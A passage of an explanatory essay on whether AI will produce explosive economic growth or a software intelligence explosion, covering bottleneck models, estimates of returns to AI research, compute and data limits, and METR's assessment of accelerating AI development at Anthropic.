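This calculation leaves out what happens to the people whose work AI has taken over. If a third of the economy's workers and equipment moved to the other two thirds, they would increase the inputs there by half. The ceiling would then be 1.5 times as high:

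| *σ* | Output if nobody moves | Output if everyone moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.14 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| 0.75 | 3.4 times | 5.1 times |

The last column is too optimistic, because a lawyer can't quickly become an electrician and some equipment is useless for other work. But moving people and equipment matters more as AI takes over more of the work. If AI did 95% of the economy's work with infinite productivity, output at *σ* = 0.3 would rise 3.6-fold if nobody moved and about 72-fold if everyone moved to the remaining 5%. The few tasks left to humans limit output much less when most of the population is free to do them.

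The economy could also reach a ceiling on output quickly. An 18% gain spread over ten years adds less than two percentage points to growth each year, but the same gain in a single year would mean growth of at least 18%. The bottleneck argument therefore depends on automation being gradual as well as incomplete.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American private businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, and had only kept improving the machines for tasks already automated, they would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. Most growth came from giving machines new tasks, which then benefited from the machines' rapid improvement.

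This estimate relies on an unusual source, ChatGPT's answers about which tasks are essential in each industry and when machines took them over. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the minimum advantage of machines over people in yearly productivity growth drops from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. The estimate is less sensitive to *σ*, and the loss is still at least 57% when *σ* is 0.1. The finding is plausible, but the 87% is a rough estimate.

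### Feedback between sectors

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future, firms can move workers between tasks, and automation helps people find new ideas, which lead to more automation. Growth speeds up, but how quickly depends on which part of history AI resembles.

If AI continues the pattern of American business as a whole, growth rises from 2% a year to only about 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than under constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

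*Weak links and limits to economic growth*, a July 2026 response to Jones's work, argues that even the faster scenario is too slow. The fastest case it discusses reaches 13% growth by 2040, but the paper predicts at least 30% by then because it expects automation to come earlier. The two sides agree on much of the mechanism and disagree mainly about when machines will take over the remaining work.

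In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) get far faster growth by modelling research as a network. Better software can speed up research on computer chips, for example, and better chips can speed up research on software. Higher output also pays for more research everywhere. Growth explodes if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

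In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, they fully automate software research and 5% of research in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. They add that bottlenecks do not change this conclusion if automation advances fast enough, which matches the footnote in the 2017 paper. The growth forecast therefore depends mainly on the assumed speed of automation, and a model that assumes gradual automation over decades will produce gradual growth over that period.

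Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* likewise reports a model in which growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires automating about 50 to 70% of them. The model's developers were surprised that so little automation was needed. Such results show that partial automation can in principle produce very fast growth, but not that real firms would reorganise production that quickly, since new technologies have usually taken years or decades to spread.

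### Growth of 5% or growth of 15%?

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they don't expect an explosion in economic growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4–5% is a much more reasonable baseline, though they decline to call that figure a forecast and describe the uncertainty as enormous.

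They dispute three predictions in particular. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to something like 10–15% a year. The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that the coming decade could see 30% a year or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas interpret as growth of 100% a year. (A doubling every five years would also fit his words and needs only 15%.)

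Moll and Imas recommend thinking about how rich people would be after 15 years before choosing a growth rate:

| Yearly growth | Size of the economy after 15 years |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times |
| 15% | 8.1 times |
| 30% | 51 times |
| 100% | about 33,000 times |

This is a useful check on casual claims of 30% growth. It is a weaker argument that such growth won't happen, because people have poor intuitions about how rich a society could become. A farmer in 1700 would have found today's incomes just as hard to believe.

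Their main argument is that double-digit growth requires five things at once:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes, instead of shifting their spending to work that still needs people or scarce materials.
- Somebody can afford the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- Cyberattacks using AI do not destroy much of the gain.
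- AI automates research and makes technology advance explosively.

The second condition repeats Baumol's point. Moll and Imas admit that nothing in standard growth theory rules out double-digit growth, and that an ordinary textbook model can produce it with reasonable-looking numbers. The first condition is the most open to challenge, since Davidson and colleagues get explosive growth from very little automation outside software research. If their model is roughly right, the explosion could cause economy-wide automation rather than require it first.

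Moll has bet on his view. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho win $60,000 unless inflation-adjusted American output per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. If it does, they pay $240,000 to the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Output has to exceed its previous peak by at least 15%, so a recovery from a recession doesn't count.

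At these odds, the bet is fair if the chance of such a year is 20%. MacAskill's side may put the chance well above that and Moll's side well below it, but the bet doesn't show how far. Money would also probably be worth less to the winners after such explosive growth, so someone who thought the chance was 25% might reasonably refuse the bet. The bet gives little information about the chance of 10% growth, which would contradict Moll's article but still count as a win for him.

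### The boom so far

AI has clearly increased American output through the construction of data centres, but not by much. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that this construction had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to compare the actual economy with one in which data centre spending had stayed on its earlier trend.

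Spending was above that trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about three quarters of the extra spending went to imports, which add nothing to American GDP. The boom in AI companies' shares also made people richer and more willing to spend. Together, the construction and the share prices had raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

These figures cover only the extra demand for goods and services, and leave out anything that AI helps people produce. Furman thinks that AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Using data mostly available by June, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also found small effects on productivity so far in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They attribute productivity's recent pickup to causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

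Very capable AI has therefore coexisted with fairly ordinary growth, as Moll and Imas would expect. But slow adoption would produce the same figures even without bottlenecks. The figures are also compatible with a later explosion in growth. In Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, full automation and permanent human bottlenecks look the same for the next 75 years, but growth eventually explodes under full automation and fades to about 0.5% with permanent bottlenecks.

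### If robots do the physical work

The human bottleneck disappears once machines can do every essential task more cheaply than people. Since most jobs require some action in the physical world, reaching that point would require capable robots as well as software. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* observes that the argument for explosive growth gets vaguer here, because its supporters assume that progress on cognitive tasks will carry over to physical work.

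Suppose robots can build and run everything, including more robots. The stock of machines then grows each year at a rate equal to the share of output that people invest, multiplied by the output per unit of machinery, minus the share of machines that wear out. Jones and Tonetti's model starts with people investing 20% of output, machines producing 40% of their own value each year, and 5% of machines wearing out each year. The stock therefore grows by 20% × 40% − 5% = 3% a year.

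Full automation would not immediately raise that number, but growth would no longer slow down as machines accumulated, because new machines would not need workers. For growth to reach 15%, machines would also have to produce their own value in one year instead of two and a half, or people would have to invest half of output instead of a fifth. Better technology could make machines that productive, and much higher profits might encourage people to invest that much.

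Land, minerals and energy would still be scarce, and some people would still prefer a human nurse or teacher. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that people who raise such objections rarely specify how much growth these limits would allow. The criticism is fair for physical limits, because a cap on output at a hundred times its present level would still let the economy grow by 15% a year for 33 years.

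A preference for human services could keep measured growth low however much robots produced. People would spend most of their income on services such as nursing, teaching and haircuts, and robots' output would become so cheap that producing more of it would add little to measured growth.

### Power without growth

Products that AI makes cheap can still be very powerful. Suppose military drones make up 2% of a country's output. If AI lets its factories produce a hundred times as many, total output rises by only about 2% at *σ* = 0.5. Infinitely productive software would also add only about 2%, even though it could include tools for breaking into almost any computer. GDP values each product by what buyers pay for a little more of it, which is a poor measure of how useful it is in a war or a coup. Slow growth therefore doesn't rule out the loss of control that concerns Kokotajlo.

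Bottlenecks can also make an economy easier to attack. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that they may speed up the risks of AI while slowing its benefits, because damage to one essential link can cause large losses. His example is someone who uses an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. In the economy with two equally weighted tasks, making one task ten times as productive raises output by 82%, while cutting its productivity to a tenth of the original level lowers output by 82%.

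## Whether diminishing returns and scarce computing power would stop self-improvement

The reasoning about bottlenecks also applies inside an AI company, which combines researchers, computers and AI systems to produce better AI. The resulting objection to Good's intelligence explosion runs roughly as follows:

1. Each improvement in AI takes more research than the one before.
2. Research also requires experiments, and a company has only so many computers to run them on.
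3. Extra AI researchers cannot make up for missing experiments.
4. So self-improvement will slow down, even if AI does all the research.

The objection matters most for a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI progress keeps accelerating through better software alone, while an AI company's computers and human staff stay the same. Chip factories take years to build, so software is the part of AI that could improve fastest.

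### Ideas get harder to find

The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues reported in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip at the usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found similar trends elsewhere. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) write in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that industries from agriculture to semiconductors need ever more research to keep growing at the same rate.

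AI researchers have likewise used up some easy gains. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. A company can make each correction only once.

But unlike improvements in the chip industry, each improvement in self-improving AI also adds to the supply of researchers. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a simple model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). At first, a company's computers can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two AI researchers. Whether progress then speeds up depends on how many papers the next doubling takes.

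| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers at work | If papers needed triple each time | If papers needed rise by half each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 papers, 6.8 months | 6.8 papers, 0.8 months |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the first, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce, so progress slows. In the second, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and efficiency in theory becomes infinite after eight months. The threshold between the two cases is where each doubling of efficiency takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

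### The research equation

Economists usually describe this contest with an equation from a growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995:

yearly improvement in *A* = *δ* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

Here *A* is the level of the software, measured by how much research a given computer can do with it. *R* is research effort and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* accounts for researchers partly repeating one another's work when they work at the same time. If *λ* is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress, but if it is 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times the effort. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

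If AI does all the research on a fixed set of computers, software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research effort, so *R* is proportional to *A*. The yearly improvement is then proportional to *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*), and the growth rate, which is that improvement divided by *A*, is proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*). As the software improves, the growth rate rises if *λ* is greater than *β* and falls if *λ* is smaller.

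The ratio *λ*/*β* is the returns to research, *r*. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates. *r* equals the number of times the software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once, so it can be estimated from past data by dividing the growth rate of the software by the growth rate of research effort.

Without duplication, each doubling of the software takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last, but twice as much research effort is available, so it takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 times as long. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

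| *r* | Research needed compared with the last doubling | Time needed compared with the last doubling | Software after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 35% longer | 7.6 times as good |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 16 times as good |
| 1.5 | 1.6 times | 21% less | about 190 times as good |
| 3 | 1.3 times | 37% less | infinitely good after 16 months |

At *r* = 1.5, the doublings take 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3 months and so on. These times add up to about 29 months, by which point growth is unlimited on paper. If *r* stays the same, duplication would delay this date, but it would still arrive. With *λ* at 0.5 instead of 1, each doubling takes only 11% less time than the last, and the total is about 55 months.

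Progress can be fast even when *r* is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a company whose software is already doubling every month when AI takes over the research, with *r* at 0.7. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The software would improve about 30-fold in the first year, which they very roughly compare with the present yearly gain from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. But this improvement would start from systems that can already do all of AI research. Even this slowing progress could be too fast for institutions to respond to.

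### Physical limits

Nothing physical can grow to infinity, so *r* has to fall as software approaches the best that a given computer can run. At that limit, *r* would be zero because more research couldn't improve the software. The important unknown is how far away that limit is.

In the example with *r* = 1.5, the software becomes eight times as good after about 14 months. If it could get no better than that, the explosion would end after its doubling time had fallen from six months to a little under four, and few outsiders might notice it. The software could reach a limit of 1,000 times its starting level after 26 months, and a limit of a million times after just under 29. These times are somewhat too short, because returns would probably diminish well before the software reached its limit. Still, a more distant limit hardly changes when the explosion happens, but greatly changes how good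 the company's software is at the end.

Eth and Davidson see no good reason to think the limit to improvement is only slightly above the first AI that can do all AI research. Human societies still gain from larger populations and more specialisation, so people have not reached any obvious ceiling. Developers will also probably train such an AI with far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests that much more efficient training is possible. These are good reasons to expect some room for improvement, but they do not establish whether it is a factor of ten or a million.

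### How long each cycle takes

The equation also treats improvement as continuous, as if a company benefited from each idea the moment someone had it. In practice, the company has to design, train, test and deploy a new system before that system can help design the next one. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. He shows that growth can become infinite by a definite date only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

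Suppose a training run can never take less than a month. In the example with *r* = 1.5, the company could keep to the predicted curve for about two years, until eight doublings had made its software 256 times as good. The ninth doubling would have to take less than a month, so to stay on the curve the company would then need to fit more than one doubling into each training run.

Ord draws attention to growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, and self-improving software might grow this way. If one monthly cycle doubled the software's quality, the next quadrupled it, the one after that improved it eightfold, and the pattern continued, ten cycles would make it 36 quadrillion times as good. Ord's result therefore corrects forecasts of unlimited growth within a fixed number of months, but it is much less reassuring about software becoming thousands of times better in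 a year.

Training the largest models now takes months, which could slow self-improvement. Eth and Davidson reply that companies can choose to shorten training. If better methods make training 30 times as efficient, a company could train a system with ten times as much effective computing in a third of the time. Companies would also have more reason to shorten training, because a system that takes months to train might be out of date when it is finished. Using some of the efficiency gains this way would delay an explosion rather than prevent it, as long as each run could be made shorter than the last. Ord expects the fastest phase to end when the time needed to produce each new generation of AI cannot shrink any further.

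### Estimates of the returns to research

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of *r* for several kinds of software. Most came from Epoch AI, which compared improvements in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 |
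| Solving logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The figure for image recognition has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. The last figure is Eth and Davidson's own very rough estimate. They divided the median improvement in algorithms, 28% a year, by the growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates, about 7% a year.

They then made three adjustments. Better fine-tuning and tools might double *r*, and so might new capabilities that measures of efficiency leave out. These two adjustments gave a best guess of 1 to 4. But all the historical gains came while computing power was growing, so they cut the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a company with fixed hardware. The final range makes an explosion plausible but not assured, and it depends at least as much on these adjustments, which are largely judgement, as on the data.

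Tadepalli objects to a different part of this approach, the assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. If that were true, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates progress in efficiency, which is how much work AI does with a given amount of computing on tasks it can already perform, from progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks it can perform at all.

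An explosion requires fast enough progress in both efficiency and capability, which means the returns to each must exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold back the rest, as haircuts did in Baumol's economy. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

Each year, AI became about 2.5 times as efficient, while research staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. The logarithmic growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives estimated returns of 1.07.

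Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which measure the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61, the returns to capability are 3.45.

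Both figures are above 1, but the margin for efficiency is tiny. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns exceed 1, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only efficiency falls short | 37% |
| Only capability falls short | 7% |
| Both fall short | 7% |

He warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the input ranges he chose. The more reliable finding is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because its returns were the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs would.

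### Is the loop too weak?

Sceptics have tended to look at how much AI currently helps its developers. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to progress much faster than nearly any other technology, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

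Cunningham and colleagues, whose model Naam links to beside his chart of the loop's strength, estimate that the loop is closer to the threshold. They measure AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index and calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. If these gains compound, a normal year's progress of about 14 points makes research about 3.3 times as productive, compared with about seven times at the threshold. To reach 15%, the loop would have to be about 1.7 times as strong, and they think it has been getting stronger.

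The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found in November that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of progress had required more research spending than the last, as Noah Smith reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They also fitted a model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

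| Estimate | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Doublings of software per doubling of research, with hardware fixed | 0.5 to 2, with a threshold of 1 |
| Tadepalli | Returns to efficiency and to capability | 1.07 and 3.45, with a threshold of 1 for each |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Gain in research productivity per point of AI capability | About 9%, with a threshold of 15% |
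| Naam | Strength of the present loop | Between a tenth and a fifth of what is needed |
| Garicano and Imas | Research spending per unit of progress | Rising |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Naam, like Cunningham and colleagues, measures a loop in which people still do much of the work, while Eth and Davidson ask what would happen once AI did all of it.

Suppose the work of people and AI simply adds up, and AI does 10% of it. Making AI twice as productive then raises total research effort by 10%. If AI does 90% of the work, the same improvement raises total effort by 90%. The feedback loop is nine times as strong in the second case, although ideas are no easier to find. A loop that is five or ten times too weak today could therefore become strong enough through automation alone. Naam also argues that each gain in capability should produce a smaller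 speed-up than the last. That could keep the loop weak, but measuring the loop's present strength cannot show that it will.

The difference between Naam's conclusions and those of Cunningham and colleagues probably has more to do with data. Naam relies heavily on figures from OpenAI, which suggest that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. Engineers' own reports may overstate how much AI helps them, since writing code twice as fast does not necessarily mean making discoveries twice as fast.

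Garicano and Imas's finding about costs is compatible with an explosion. At *r* = 1.5, every doubling of the software takes about 59% more research than the last, yet progress still accelerates. This growing research requirement counts against an explosion only if it rises faster than AI adds to the supply of research. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find shows that *β* is above zero, but the objection holds only if *β* is above *λ*.

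The answer can also depend on the choice of efficiency data. Tadepalli combined four sources, and dividing each source's figure by the same growth in research staff gives very different estimates of the returns.

| Evidence | Gain in efficiency per year | Returns to efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Price of running open-weight models at a fixed test score, adjusted for better hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
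| Computing needed to train language models to a fixed standard | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computing needed to train image recognition to a fixed standard | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Improvements that help language models equally at any size | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

The last row comes from experiments by Gundlach and colleagues and leaves out the Transformer and other changes whose benefits grow with computing power. If computing power stopped growing, those benefits would stop growing too, which is a serious problem for anyone who projects past progress onto a company with fixed hardware.

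However, returns of 0.10 are probably too pessimistic. If models stayed the same size, the Transformer's advantage over older designs would stop growing, but a new invention would still immediately bring whatever advantage it had at that size. A company with today's computers could also look for methods that work well only in very large models, though it couldn't move on to even larger models after finding the easiest ones.

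### Researchers without experiments

Tadepalli's model includes only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not the computing power they would need for experiments, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

How serious this bottleneck is depends on whether more thinking can replace more experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two, using figures on staff, wages and computing for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages during this period. If companies can easily use computers in place of researchers, they should have bought much more computing per employee.

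In the first model, companies used about 2.6% more computing per employee whenever computing became 1% cheaper relative to wages. This is an estimated elasticity of 2.58, so researchers and computing are strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu's second model accounts for the growing size of AI systems. A researcher who wants to know whether an idea works in the largest models may have to test it in a model of nearly that size, and such tests have become far more expensive. The second model therefore replaces computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support. This changed the estimated elasticity to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

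The two results have opposite consequences. Suppose researchers and experiments matter equally at the start, and AI then provides 1,000 times as much research labour while the number of experiments stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 (first model) | about 330-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0 (close to the second model) | none |

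If the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labor is below 1, adding labor without more computing power can raise research effort only up to a limit. An intelligence explosion would then require improvements to make further improvements easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because it would mean that progress accelerates even with a fixed number of human researchers.

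Neither estimate is strong. Both are based on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu assumed that OpenAI's 2024 split of computing between research and training, one part to three, applied to every company in every year. In the second model, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so the data provide little evidence of how companies respond when it does. If the first model were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed its estimate, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero.

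Even an elasticity of 1, the boundary between substitutes and complements, could stop an explosion. If staff and experiments each count for half of research effort, and computing for experiments grew fourfold a year, as it did for training, then research effort grew about threefold a year instead of 2.4-fold. That would lower Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 0.8. With computing fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers would raise research effort by only about 41%, which halves the effective returns to about 0.4. Progress would then slow unless capability gains or better experiments made up a large shortfall.

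### Can AI get more out of each experiment?

One reply is that better software lets researchers run more experiments with the same computing power, but this holds only for experiments on models of a fixed standard. If a laptop could train a model as good as GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Experiments that have to keep up with the frontier would not become easier to run, because an AI company would use the same improvements to build better frontier systems. If it always uses three times as much computing power for training as for research, it has enough for a third of one full-size experiment per training run, however efficient its software becomes.

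Small experiments may be enough, though. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. At that scale, the company in the example could run about 330 experiments instead of a third of one. A fixed advantage of this kind raises the limit without removing it, but the limit would keep rising if AI researchers kept getting better at predicting large results from small tests.

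Small tests can also mislead. Someone who had tried the Transformer only in very small models could have underestimated it badly.

AI researchers could also waste fewer experiments. They could check every line of code for errors, think harder about which ideas to test and stop a run as soon as its result was clear. If researchers currently learn nothing from half of all experiments, perfect planning would double the number of useful ones, but a company could make that gain only once. Finally, researchers could concentrate on methods that need little computing, such as better instructions and tools for existing models. It is unknown how much these methods could improve AI without new large training runs.

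In a later research note on the same question, published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham list possible shortages of data, experiments and computing for training or running AI. They judge that there isn't overwhelming evidence for any of these, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their view is reasonable for experiments, where the evidence is too weak to justify much confidence on either side.

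### Computing power is still growing

Companies will keep getting more chips. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026). That is about 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Capacity to run AI agents has grown faster, largely because newer chips are better at running them. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the agent-running capacity of all chips sold to date rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and expects this growth to slow.

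When *r* is below 1, sustained software progress depends on growing computing power. With fixed hardware and *r* = 0.7, software progress gradually slows toward zero. If hardware grows at a steady rate instead, the growth rate of software settles at *r*/(1 − *r*) times that of hardware, or about 2.3 times. With computing power growing 2.5-fold a year, software would eventually improve about 8.5-fold a year, doubling roughly every four months. This is faster than in any row of Tadepalli's evidence, though it would not be an explosion.

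This calculation assumes that AI researchers do not run short of computing power for experiments. If research depended only on experiments, research effort would grow no faster than computing power, and software would improve only about 1.9-fold a year at the same *r*. So if the supply of chips keeps growing, scarce computing power could still slow progress considerably, but it would not stop it.

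Computing power cannot keep growing 2.5-fold a year indefinitely, since ten years at that rate would multiply it by about 9,500. Cunningham and colleagues expect that shortages of electricity or capital, or the size of the economy, may limit this growth. AI might postpone those limits by designing better chips. Davidson estimated *r* for computing hardware at about 7 historically, and at about 5 for the kind of chip used in AI, though Eth and Davidson say these figures may be somewhat too high. Hardware research therefore seems to have had higher returns than software research. But a better chip design is useful only after a factory has made the chips, so each round of improvement takes much longer than in software.

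### Running out of data

AI systems also need text to learn from, and people have written a limited amount. DeepMind advises developers to increase model size and training text by the same proportion. The computing needed is roughly proportional to the two multiplied together, so if computing grows fourfold a year, a company following this advice would need twice as much text each year and about 1,000 times as much after ten years.

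A software explosion would not by itself require a growing supply of text, because a company with fixed computers can process only a fixed amount of text in a given time. Its AI systems would instead have to learn more from the same text, as some past progress has allowed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Ho and colleagues argued in 2024 that most algorithmic progress lets systems learn more from the same data, which would mean that data is unlikely to become a bottleneck. Other researchers disagree, and nobody knows how much more a system can learn from text it has already been trained on extensively.

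AI can also produce its own practice material when a computer can check the answers. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, thinks this is why AI went so quickly from failing at arithmetic to solving famous problems in mathematics. He argues that computers can also check the results of AI research, and that AI will soon improve at it in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this possibility by distinguishing faster progress in the narrow skills of AI research from faster progress in the broad skills that most of the economy uses.

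The comparison with mathematics works well for small, well-defined research tasks, such as making a piece of code run faster, but less well for the discoveries that matter most. A computer can often check a proof in minutes, but the only sure way to check that a new training method works in a very large model is to train one. Giving an AI thousands of rounds of practice at inventing such methods would therefore take enough computing power for thousands of training runs.

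## Whether AI progress has sped up since AI joined the research

If AI is already speeding up AI research, companies that use AI heavily should be improving their models faster than before. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 checking whether this was happening. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had until October 2025, but Anthropic kept most of the best evidence secret.

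### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

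The main measurement is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index of this kind is calculated by estimating each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, using the values that best fit all the scores. This puts models on one scale even if they were given different tests. METR also included models that Anthropic never released, dating each from when most employees could use it.

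Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Choices made in the analysis matter at least as much.

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
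| METR's alternative assumptions, for example about how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

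METR's overall estimate of "around twice" also draws on evidence that outsiders cannot see. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. Not everyone on METR's team agreed with the estimate, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

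The redactions prevent readers from checking METR's reasoning, but they are not evidence that METR exaggerated. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. Anthropic was less sure in a private version of the same document, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's judgement that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also calls it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

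### Did AI cause the acceleration?

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up AI caused.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that dates from 2024. Across the industry, the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores didn't start rising faster until late 2025, when their rate of increase also roughly doubled. Each company has therefore sped up once. Nobody credited OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, which were still too weak, so perhaps Anthropic just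 benefited from reasoning training a year later.

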